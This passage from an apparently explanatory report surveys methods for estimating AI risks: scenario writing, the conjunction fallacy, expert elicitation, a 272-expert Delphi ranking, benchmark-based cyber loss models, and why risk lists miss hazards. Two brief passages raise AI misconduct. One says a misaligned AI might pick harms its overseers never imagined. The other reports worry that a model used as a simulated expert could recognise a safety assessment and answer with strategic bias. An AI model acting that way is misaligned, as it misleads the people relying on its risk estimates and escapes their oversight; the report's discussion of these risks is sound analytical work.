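Carpenter and colleagues calculate the error an analyst makes by relying on observed events alone. Let λ be the average number of times a year that an imagined catastrophe occurs, and ξ its average loss. If the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many losses occur, the expected loss per year is λξ. A team that follows the six steps includes this amount in its total.

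An analyst who doesn't speculate may still happen to notice the risk. Call the probability of that π. If she notices it, she includes λξ, and if she doesn't, she includes nothing:

her average estimate = π × λξ + (1 − π) × 0 = πλξ

her error relative to the team = πλξ − λξ = (π − 1)λξ

Both estimates include the observed catastrophes, so those cancel when we compare the two. Suppose π is 0.2 and the catastrophe happens once a century (λ = 0.01) and costs $100 billion. The team expects a loss of $1 billion a year. The analyst's error is, on average, (0.2 − 1) × 0.01 × $100 billion = −$0.8 billion a year, because one analyst in five would write $1 billion and the other four would write nothing.

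The errors add up across risks, so an analyst with the same chance of missing each of ten such catastrophes would underestimate the expected yearly loss by $8 billion. She would also underestimate how much losses can vary from year to year, which matters to anyone who has to hold reserves. If every catastrophe costs exactly $100 billion, the team estimates that the standard deviation of the yearly loss from one of these risks is $10 billion. In the paper's model, the analyst sees only a fifth of the variance, so her estimate of the standard deviation is about $4.5 billion.

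The gap narrows as π rises. At π = 0.5, the error is −$0.5 billion. Casual discussion of AI risks might raise π without any formal process, so Carpenter and colleagues conclude that speculation is most valuable early on. They recommend another round only if the expected benefits, which include better estimates and new safeguards, cover the cost of writing and pricing the narrative.

### Testing the result

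The algebra is correct, but it measures how far the analyst's estimate is from the team's estimate rather than from the true expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the analyst cannot estimate imagined risks better than the team can. But if the catastrophe actually happens once in a thousand years, the true expected loss is $0.1 billion a year. The team's estimate of $1 billion is then $0.9 billion too high, while the analyst's average of $0.2 billion is only $0.1 billion too high.

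More generally, if the team's estimate is c times the truth, it is too high by (c − 1) times the truth. The analyst's average is too low by (1 − 0.2c) times the truth, as long as c is below 5. The two errors are equal at c = 1.67, so the analyst's average is closer when the team overstates the risk by more than two-thirds. An overstatement of two-thirds would be small for a catastrophe that has never happened. But the analyst's greater accuracy is of little use, because it comes mostly from the four analysts in five who missed the risk altogether and would do nothing to prevent it.

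Carpenter and colleagues consider the risk of exaggeration. An estimate inflated by anxiety could push the total past the threshold at which a regulator would ban or delay AI, and an analyst who never heard of the risk might avoid that false alarm. This is the main reason for keeping narrators and underwriters apart, since sceptical underwriters can give a lurid story a very low frequency. They would have to be very sceptical, because if the narrators raise the loss from $100 billion to $10 trillion, the underwriters must cut the frequency a hundredfold just to keep the expected loss the same. Carpenter and colleagues present no trial of their process with real underwriters, and they say the best way to find out whether it has value is to try it.

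Unimagined risks drop out of the formula because the team and the analyst both miss them. Suppose these risks cost $5 billion a year. If the team is right about the imagined catastrophe, the analyst's total is $5.8 billion too low and the team's is still $5 billion too low. In a footnote, Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they haven't imagined, while a naive analyst might assume that these are very large. An analyst who added a rough allowance for unimagined risks could easily be more accurate than a team that estimated the cost of fifty narratives but added no allowance.

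Criminals could also learn from published narratives, and a misaligned AI system might use them to choose harms that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some narratives private, but that weakens step 5 and makes it harder for outsiders to notice what the narrators left out.

### The conjunction fallacy

A detailed story is often easier to believe than a vague one, although adding details cannot make it more probable. The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens, and judging it to be higher is called the conjunction fallacy.

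In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate each description's probability from 1 to 9, which gave them no reason to read it that way. The feminist bank teller averaged 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5, and 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher. The error was less common when people had to choose which description to bet $10 on (56%), and among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36% on the rating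 scale).

Expertise in the subject did not help. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for whom partial paralysis would be very unusual and shortness of breath typical. On average across five cases, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. They also found the same error in political forecasting, which closely resembles scenario writing.

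This objection applies to the time-zone story. Suppose that its main steps have these probabilities in a given year, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened: a package becomes that popular (0.5), a hostile stranger takes it over (0.01), the check misses the new version (0.5), and the old approval still covers it (0.8). The probability of all four is 0.002. Adding the detail that nobody can act over the weekend (0.3) reduces it to 0.0006. Yet that detail makes the story feel real, because most people have worked somewhere that nobody could reach on a Friday night.

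A defender of scenarios can reply that scenarios are meant to find risks, which other people should then estimate. The weekend is useless as evidence of probability, but it helped the assessors discover that the developer needed a duty officer. The UK scenarios include no probabilities that could be distorted, and in dark speculation, people who didn't write the story make the estimates.

The reply is right about the purpose of scenarios but too optimistic about the separate estimators. Underwriters read the same vivid story as everyone else, and the physicians hadn't written their cases either. Tversky and Kahneman also found the pattern when some people judged only the detailed description and others only the general one. An underwriter given one narrative and nothing to compare it with is in the same position as those who saw only the detailed description.

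It would help to settle what the underwriters are estimating before they read anything. The probability of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta on that Tuesday is practically zero, and the story is useful only because it represents a class of attacks, so λ has to be the frequency of the class. For the coding agent, the agency could ask how often a package that the agent has installed at more than 100 companies becomes malicious by any route, including a stolen account, a bribed volunteer or a helpful stranger. The classes must not overlap, or the total will count some catastrophes twice. The underwriters could estimate the frequency of the class, then read the story and explain any change to their estimate. The lower error rates among people who were betting or had studied statistics suggest that the wording of the question and the choice of estimators also matter. Formal methods of eliciting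 probabilities try to control both.

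## Expert elicitation and the ranking of risks

When there is too little data to calculate a risk, assessors ask experts for a probability. Expert elicitation does this with a fixed procedure for questioning several experts and combining their answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early attempts to quantify AI risks have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, since many of the harms have no precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses the method to estimate the risks of power plants.

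### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends the same questions to every panel member, and each answers separately and gives reasons. The facilitator returns an anonymous summary of the answers, and the members may revise their own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

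Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict a well-known professor and the professor back down without embarrassment. But people whose answers are far from the rest may move towards the middle just because they are alone, so the answers can converge from round to round without getting any better.

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts first research a question and privately give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Then they see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

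Since the experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert their ranges to the same level before comparing them. Suppose an engineer's best guess is 10%, and she is 60% confident that the true value is between 6% and 14%. To turn this into a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives 4% to 16%.

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers only the facilitator knows. For the coding agent, a test question might be how many of last year's hostile packages stayed in a public registry for more than a week.

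For each question, an expert gives three values, and thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into the four ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did:

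calibration = P(χ² > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into range i, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

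In this invented example, the developer of the coding agent has added the explicit approval planned in CA-07. The developer asks two experts what share of the hostile packages that pass the automatic check will still be approved by customers. Both experts have answered ten test questions.

| | Security researcher | Engineering manager |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
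| 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Calibration | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Information | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Calibration × information | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Estimated share approved | 8% | 40% |

The manager is overconfident, because the manager's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers and contained only six. The combined estimate is 24% with equal weights and about 15% with Cooke's weights (0.79 × 8% + 0.21 × 40%). In the fault tree, 6 hostile packages a year pass the check, so the expected number of harmful approvals is 1.4 a year with equal weights and 0.9 with Cooke's weights. The developer tolerates at most 1 a year, so it can release the agent if it uses Cooke's weights but not if it uses equal weights.

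A small change in the test results would reverse that decision. If one of the manager's two answers above the top value had fallen within the range below it, the manager's calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.10. The combined estimate would then have risen to about 23%, making the risk unacceptable again. More test questions would make the weights steadier, but the questions also have to resemble the real one, because someone who knows how long hostile packages have survived in the past may not know what tired engineers will approve.

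### A panel of 272 experts

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to rank the risks of AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 272 experts in 37 countries. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

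The researchers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and nine members worked at frontier AI companies. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. From the second round on, panellists saw charts of the group's answers and other members' anonymous reasons. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

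The 24 risks were the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, which by then covered 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Panellists rated only the risks they said they had expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, a panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights, privacy or democracy, such as a global democratic collapse.

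Panellists did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Probability with pragmatic mitigations |
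|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and acknowledge that panellists may have had different policies in mind. The reductions are therefore opinions about a vague package of safeguards, and nobody can attribute them to any particular safeguard.

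The order within the top five means almost nothing, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The intervals can also mislead, because they describe uncertainty about the panel's average, not disagreement among its members. If all 84 people who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks rated that risk, the standard deviation of their answers would be about 28 percentage points (a quarter of the interval's width times the square root of 84). That is larger than the average of 21%, and no probability can be below zero, so many panellists must have answered far below the average and a minority far above it. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

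Panellists may also have meant different things by the word. The scale puts 1 million deaths at the same level as $100 billion in losses, although most people would regard the deaths as much worse. The losses also don't have to come from a single event. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures, and at that rate losses would reach $100 billion in five years. Two panellists who both gave a probability of 10% could therefore have had very different harms in mind, such as years of discrimination and a pandemic.

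MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper it summarizes describes these numbers as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Experts on cybercrime can at least start from past losses and ask how AI might change them. They have no past frequency to start from for misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power, so an estimate of 15% or 20% reflects how worrying they find the arguments, and they could easily have answered 5% if the scale had been worded differently.

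The panel's estimates can still be roughly tested. Expected values add up even when risks are correlated, so the estimates imply that the expected number of categories reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030 is at least 2.5 out of 24. If none does, the panel was probably too pessimistic. We couldn't be certain, because the same estimates are consistent with a modest chance that many categories reach that level together, and one disaster could count in several categories. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

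### From benchmark scores to losses

Experts asked for the probability of a whole catastrophe have to do a lot of arithmetic in their heads. SaferAI, a French non-profit, instead breaks the question into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

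To choose the nine, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to change much with AI. The yearly loss from each kind of attack is then:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To succeed, an attacker has to complete several steps, such as entering a network and then running code on it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate the probability that the attacker completes each step, given that they completed the previous one, and the overall probability of success is the product of these estimates.

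In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and a successful attempt does $200,000 of damage. Each attempt has to pass three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so it succeeds with probability 0.1. The attackers cause 100 × 10 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to 15, and the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the yearly damage rises to about $65 million. The total more than triples although no factor rises by more than half, and an expert who guessed the total directly could easily miss that.

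Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to connect such estimates to real AI systems. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For every task, experts assumed that an AI system could solve it and all easier ones, then estimated each factor for attackers who had that system's help. When a new model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark score to find the corresponding estimated risk.

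This division of labour spares the experts from predicting how fast AI will improve. They only have to predict what follows if it reaches a certain level. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction is easier to check. If their model implies a tenfold increase in damage and the recorded damage hardly changes, someone can look for the wrong assumption.

The human estimates cover one of the nine scenarios, an attack on small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. The experts followed the IDEA protocol through two rounds, with an online workshop between them. Professional forecasters led the discussion.

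The experts did not always behave as the method requires. One gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave identical answers for the easiest and the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one would expect of people who knew they might be wrong. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert, 0.08 for another and 0.38 on average. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

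In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, partly because neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), which phishing depends on. They also assume that attackers have full use of a system's dangerous capabilities, so their results are much closer to the AI system's inherent risk than to the residual risk with a developer's safeguards in place.

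### Language models as experts

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than the nine volunteers could supply. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model worked through each task step by step before giving a number. A second round made little difference, so they used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for plausibility.

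On the ransomware scenario, where the two panels could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the human panel estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, and they sometimes estimated a lower risk from a system that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent if that system can also solve the easier one.

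Nobody knows the true values, so the language model may have been too cautious, or the human experts too alarmed. The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability can't exceed 1 and most of the disagreement was about quantities with no upper limit. Agreement among five characters played by one model also counts for much less than agreement among five people, since the characters share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. *Scalable Delphi* mentions an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

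Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, discuss using language models to simulate experts, following a workshop with 22 experts. Participants had doubts about simulated experts but were keen to test them, since few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues think language models' estimates can be coherent and plausible, but that nobody has shown them to be accurate. They add that groups of human experts differ so much that comparing the models' estimates with theirs shows little about their accuracy.

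Jackson and colleagues worry most about circularity, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system that poses it. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and might then give biased answers, possibly for strategic reasons. They don't want to exclude language models for this reason, but they want human experts to oversee them. A single reviewer looking for implausible numbers, as in the SaferAI study, provides fairly weak oversight, because that reviewer would catch an obviously wrong figure but would probably miss a hundred figures that were each a little too low.

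### How rankings go wrong

Even perfect estimates can produce a bad ranking if assessors combine them badly. The most familiar tool for combining them is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, whose cells are often coloured green, amber or red. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

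*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the developer of the coding agent calls a yearly probability below 10% "unlikely" and one between 10% and 50% "possible", and calls any loss between $10 million and $100 million "major". A possible major loss is red and an unlikely one is amber.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss | Colour | Expected yearly loss |
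|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes customers' files | 11% | $11 million | Red | $1.2 million |
| Hostile package spreads between customers | 9% | $90 million | Amber | $8.1 million |

The developer would deal with the deleted files first, although the other risk is almost seven times as large. The matrix puts $11 million and $90 million in the same category but 9% and 11% in different ones. Cox found that this problem is worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, and that a matrix can then do worse than a random ranking. Many AI risks follow that pattern.

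FMEA has a similar weakness. Analysts commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. But the scores are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

For example, two failures might both score 3 for difficulty of detection. The first has a severity of 9 and a frequency of 2, so its priority number is 54. The second has a severity of 4 and a frequency of 5, so its priority number is 60. If a severity of 9 stands for a loss of $10 million and a 4 for $1,000, and if a frequency of 2 stands for 1 in 100,000 tasks and a 5 for 1 in 1,000, then the first failure has an expected loss of $100 per task and the second only $1, even though the first has the lower priority number.

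The average severities in the Delphi study raise the same difficulty. Level 3 on the panel's scale means up to 99 deaths, and level 5 means more than a million. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 scores 3.0. A risk with a 40% chance of level 5 and a 60% chance of level 1 scores only 2.6, though its expected death toll is at least 400,000. The panel's real figures show a milder version of this problem. False information is among the top five risks by average severity and AI misalignment isn't, even though the panel gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%, compared with less than 13% for false information).

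The results also depend on how assessors combine the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the probability of one harm at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 44%, and of another at 5%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 7%. The first harm has the higher mean (10% against 6%), but the second has the higher median (6% against 2%). The mean is the better choice if the fifth expert may know something the others don't, since even a small chance that she is right matters a great deal, while the median is better if she misread the question, as at least one of SaferAI's experts seems to have done. Neither formula distinguishes these cases, so somebody has to read her reasons.

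Asking people which risks worry them most gives another ranking. The Delphi panellists also picked their top three concerns from all 24 risks, and weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't capture, or that risks outside their own field may have stood out more to them.

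### Calibration without feedback

Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, so over a few years they can learn how often it rains when they forecast a 70% chance. Experts on AI catastrophes get almost no such feedback. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is. An observer who initially considered both equally likely to be right would, after ten such years, give the first a 48% chance of being right and the second 52%. Cooke's test questions don't solve this problem, because they have to be about things somebody already knows. Jackson and colleagues describe the same obstacle to validating risk models.

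Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner than forecasts of AI catastrophe, and experts have often underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on other questions. Both groups gave less than a 10% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did that year. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

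This record is a reason for risk reviews not to treat a capability as safely distant just because experts do. It also supports SaferAI's decision to ask what would follow if a model reached a given benchmark score, rather than when a model will reach it. But it doesn't show that experts underestimate harm. An expert could predict a capable hacking system too late and still overestimate the harm it would cause, if defenders use the same system well.

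Subject experts tend to be more pessimistic about disasters than superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasts in which experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities, and they accept that their own panel may be less well calibrated than professional forecasters. Participants in earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as on the order of 800 million deaths rather than 1 million, so the two sets of numbers are hard to compare. The superforecasters' better record comes from questions that were settled within a few years. That is some reason to trust them on rare disasters, but not a strong one, especially as their forecasts about the Olympiad were so poor.

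### The list comes first

Experts in these studies, however well calibrated, rank only what they are given. The Delphi panel received a list of 24 risks and ten kinds of harm. One of the risks was harm to AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm could apply to an AI system. The panellists had so much trouble with the question that Saeri and colleagues left the answers out of their main results. The scale also left out harm to animals. In both cases, a low rating would have reflected the design of the questionnaire rather than the experts' views.

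Written comments are a partial remedy. One panellist asked for a separate category for people who lose a loan or a job because of a biased system, since they neither use the system nor choose it. The study did have a category for people affected by AI indirectly, so this gap was small. But if a panellist had commented on a risk that was missing entirely, that risk wouldn't have received a probability or a place in the ranking unless the researchers had added it and asked everyone again.

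SaferAI's method has the same limit, although its steps are more detailed. Its nine scenarios are weighted towards attacks that have happened before, which improves the estimates but leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible. Several participants in the 2026 workshop thought such models give lower bounds, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the figures are useful for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe. The figures can still show that a system is not safe enough, if the estimated loss from the listed scenarios alone exceeds the tolerable loss.

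## Risks that assessors leave out

Coverage is the share of the real risks that a review lists. In the earlier example, assessors listed four of the coding agent's five risks, so their coverage was 80%. They could not have known this, because counting the missing risks requires knowing what they are.

The coverage figure also depends on whether one counts risks or weights them by expected harm. The five risks in that example were equally large. If the missing one had cost customers $16 million a year and each of the others $1 million, coverage would still have been 80% by number but only 20% by expected harm, which is what customers would care about. Coverage also depends on how detailed the entries are. A register with the single entry "the agent harms a customer" covers everything but is useless, while a register that names individual hostile packages could run to a thousand entries and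 cover very little. Comparing the coverage of two registers therefore makes sense only if they describe risks in about the same detail.

### Unimagined, unheard and dropped risks

A risk can be missing from an assessment because nobody has thought of it, because the assessors never asked someone who had, or because somebody raised it and the group left it out. These could be called unimagined, unheard and dropped risks. *Dark Speculation* would count both unheard and dropped risks as imagined events, but a developer has to deal with each differently.

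We can give examples of unimagined risks only in hindsight. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) mentions the pesticide DDT, which people used widely before scientists had considered that it might have side effects. Choosing different experts would not have put those side effects on a list. Safeguards that work whatever the cause help against such risks. For the coding agent, these could include a backup of the repository or a switch that stops every copy of the agent at once. It also helps to monitor the agent after release and to include a rough allowance for unlisted harm in the total.

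Assessors can miss a risk because they didn't consult anyone who knows about it, in which case they need to invite different people. The workshop behind CA-07 consisted of two security engineers and one customer. A release engineer at almost any large customer could have told them that automated tests install a new package before anybody reviews it. Assessors can find such people and widen their own thinking, but consultation has limits. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide to controversies about hazards, points out that a journalist can consult every relevant expert and still not get the whole story, because nobody is responsible for some aspects of a hazard, such as evacuating a district hopelessly close to a factory.

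Assessors sometimes leave out a risk that someone has already raised. For example, a security engineer might say that customers could switch off the package check because it slows them down. The head of product replies that no sensible customer would, and nobody writes the risk down. Imagining more risks doesn't solve this problem. The remedy is to record every rejected risk, with the reason, who rejected it, and the facts that would reopen the question. Someone who gains nothing from an early release should read that record.

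Assessors can leave out a risk in good faith. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho ran into many serious problems during construction and were certain they had solved them. The dam collapsed in 1976, and a government committee blamed their unwarranted confidence. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate the probability of such a failure.

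### The car that will not start

Assessors could compensate for omissions if they knew roughly how much was missing. The best-known evidence that they don't is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). College students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch would account for. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned everybody that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

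These are the average answers, as percentages of all failures:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | – | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
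| "Other" if people had allowed for the gap | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

(The second group also saw the battery branch, and gave it 43.2.)

Students whose fault tree for a car left out the starting system, ignition and mischief should have moved the 39 points belonging to those branches into "other". They moved about 6 of them (16%) and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The group whose tree had no battery branch moved 28%, although that gap is fairly conspicuous to a car owner.

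In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. This is worrying for anyone who uses a register to decide on a release, because a missing entry leaves its own risk out of the total and may also make the whole product look safer.

Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did the same task. Those whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief gave "other" 21.5%, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should get 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students moved 16% on the same tree. With only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, though, the difference could partly be luck. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence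 in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the omissions.

A serious limitation of these numbers is that nobody measured why cars really failed to start, so the "right" answer for each shortened tree comes from other people's guesses about the full one. Naming a cause may inflate its estimated share, in which case the full tree was misleading too. The experiment shows that estimates depend heavily on which branches a tree includes, but not which tree gave more accurate estimates.

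The reason people behave this way is also debatable. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't on the page. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and, for example, put a bad ignition switch under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The last explanation would make the students' judgments more reasonable, since experimenters don't usually leave out half a diagram. It would also be a concern for risk reviews, because a senior manager has even better reasons to trust a register from a respected safety team.

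### Two workshops in one clinic

Assessors may miss gaps when they read somebody else's list of risks, but they might miss fewer if they build the list themselves, step by step. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues had two teams analyse the same London service, in which pharmacists look after patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

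One team spent two hours using SWIFT, the "what if" technique, and the other spent six hours, including lunch, using a healthcare version of FMEA. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both teams worked on the same day, from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks and with the same two experienced facilitators.

| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
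| Also found by the other team | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other team | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other team | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one team sometimes split a risk that the other had listed once.)

The disagreement included serious risks. The FMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further analysis. The SWIFT team partly identified five of them and missed the other seven, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose. Yet all five members of the SWIFT team and four of the five in the FMEA team said afterwards that their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

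Potts and colleagues then compared both lists with what the clinic already knew from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and meetings of its governance board, and found even less overlap. The earlier work had found that communication with other services, especially family doctors, was a key problem, but the workshops hardly discussed it. The diagram covered only what the clinic itself controlled, so nobody examined what happens when a patient passes from one organisation to another. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA team did discuss whether patients understand their treatment in general, but the topic didn't fit the structure of the exercise, so the team "parked" it and it never reached the final list.

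The study is small and can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the extra hours. Differences between the people alone may explain the result. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and few risks appeared on both lists. Whatever the cause, an organisation that runs one workshop with one method has little reason to think its list is complete. Most seem to use only one method. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), 49 did so.

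There is less evidence for AI. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several techniques, but none of the trials of STPA on AI systems described earlier had two independent teams analyse the same system. AI assessors could conceivably agree more than pharmacists do, since they read many of the same papers, but agreement for that reason would be weak evidence that they had found all the important risks.

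### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, tag them, put them back and fish again. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, they infer that the first catch was about a quarter of the fish in the lake. The method, called capture–recapture, works in the same way for two lists of risks:

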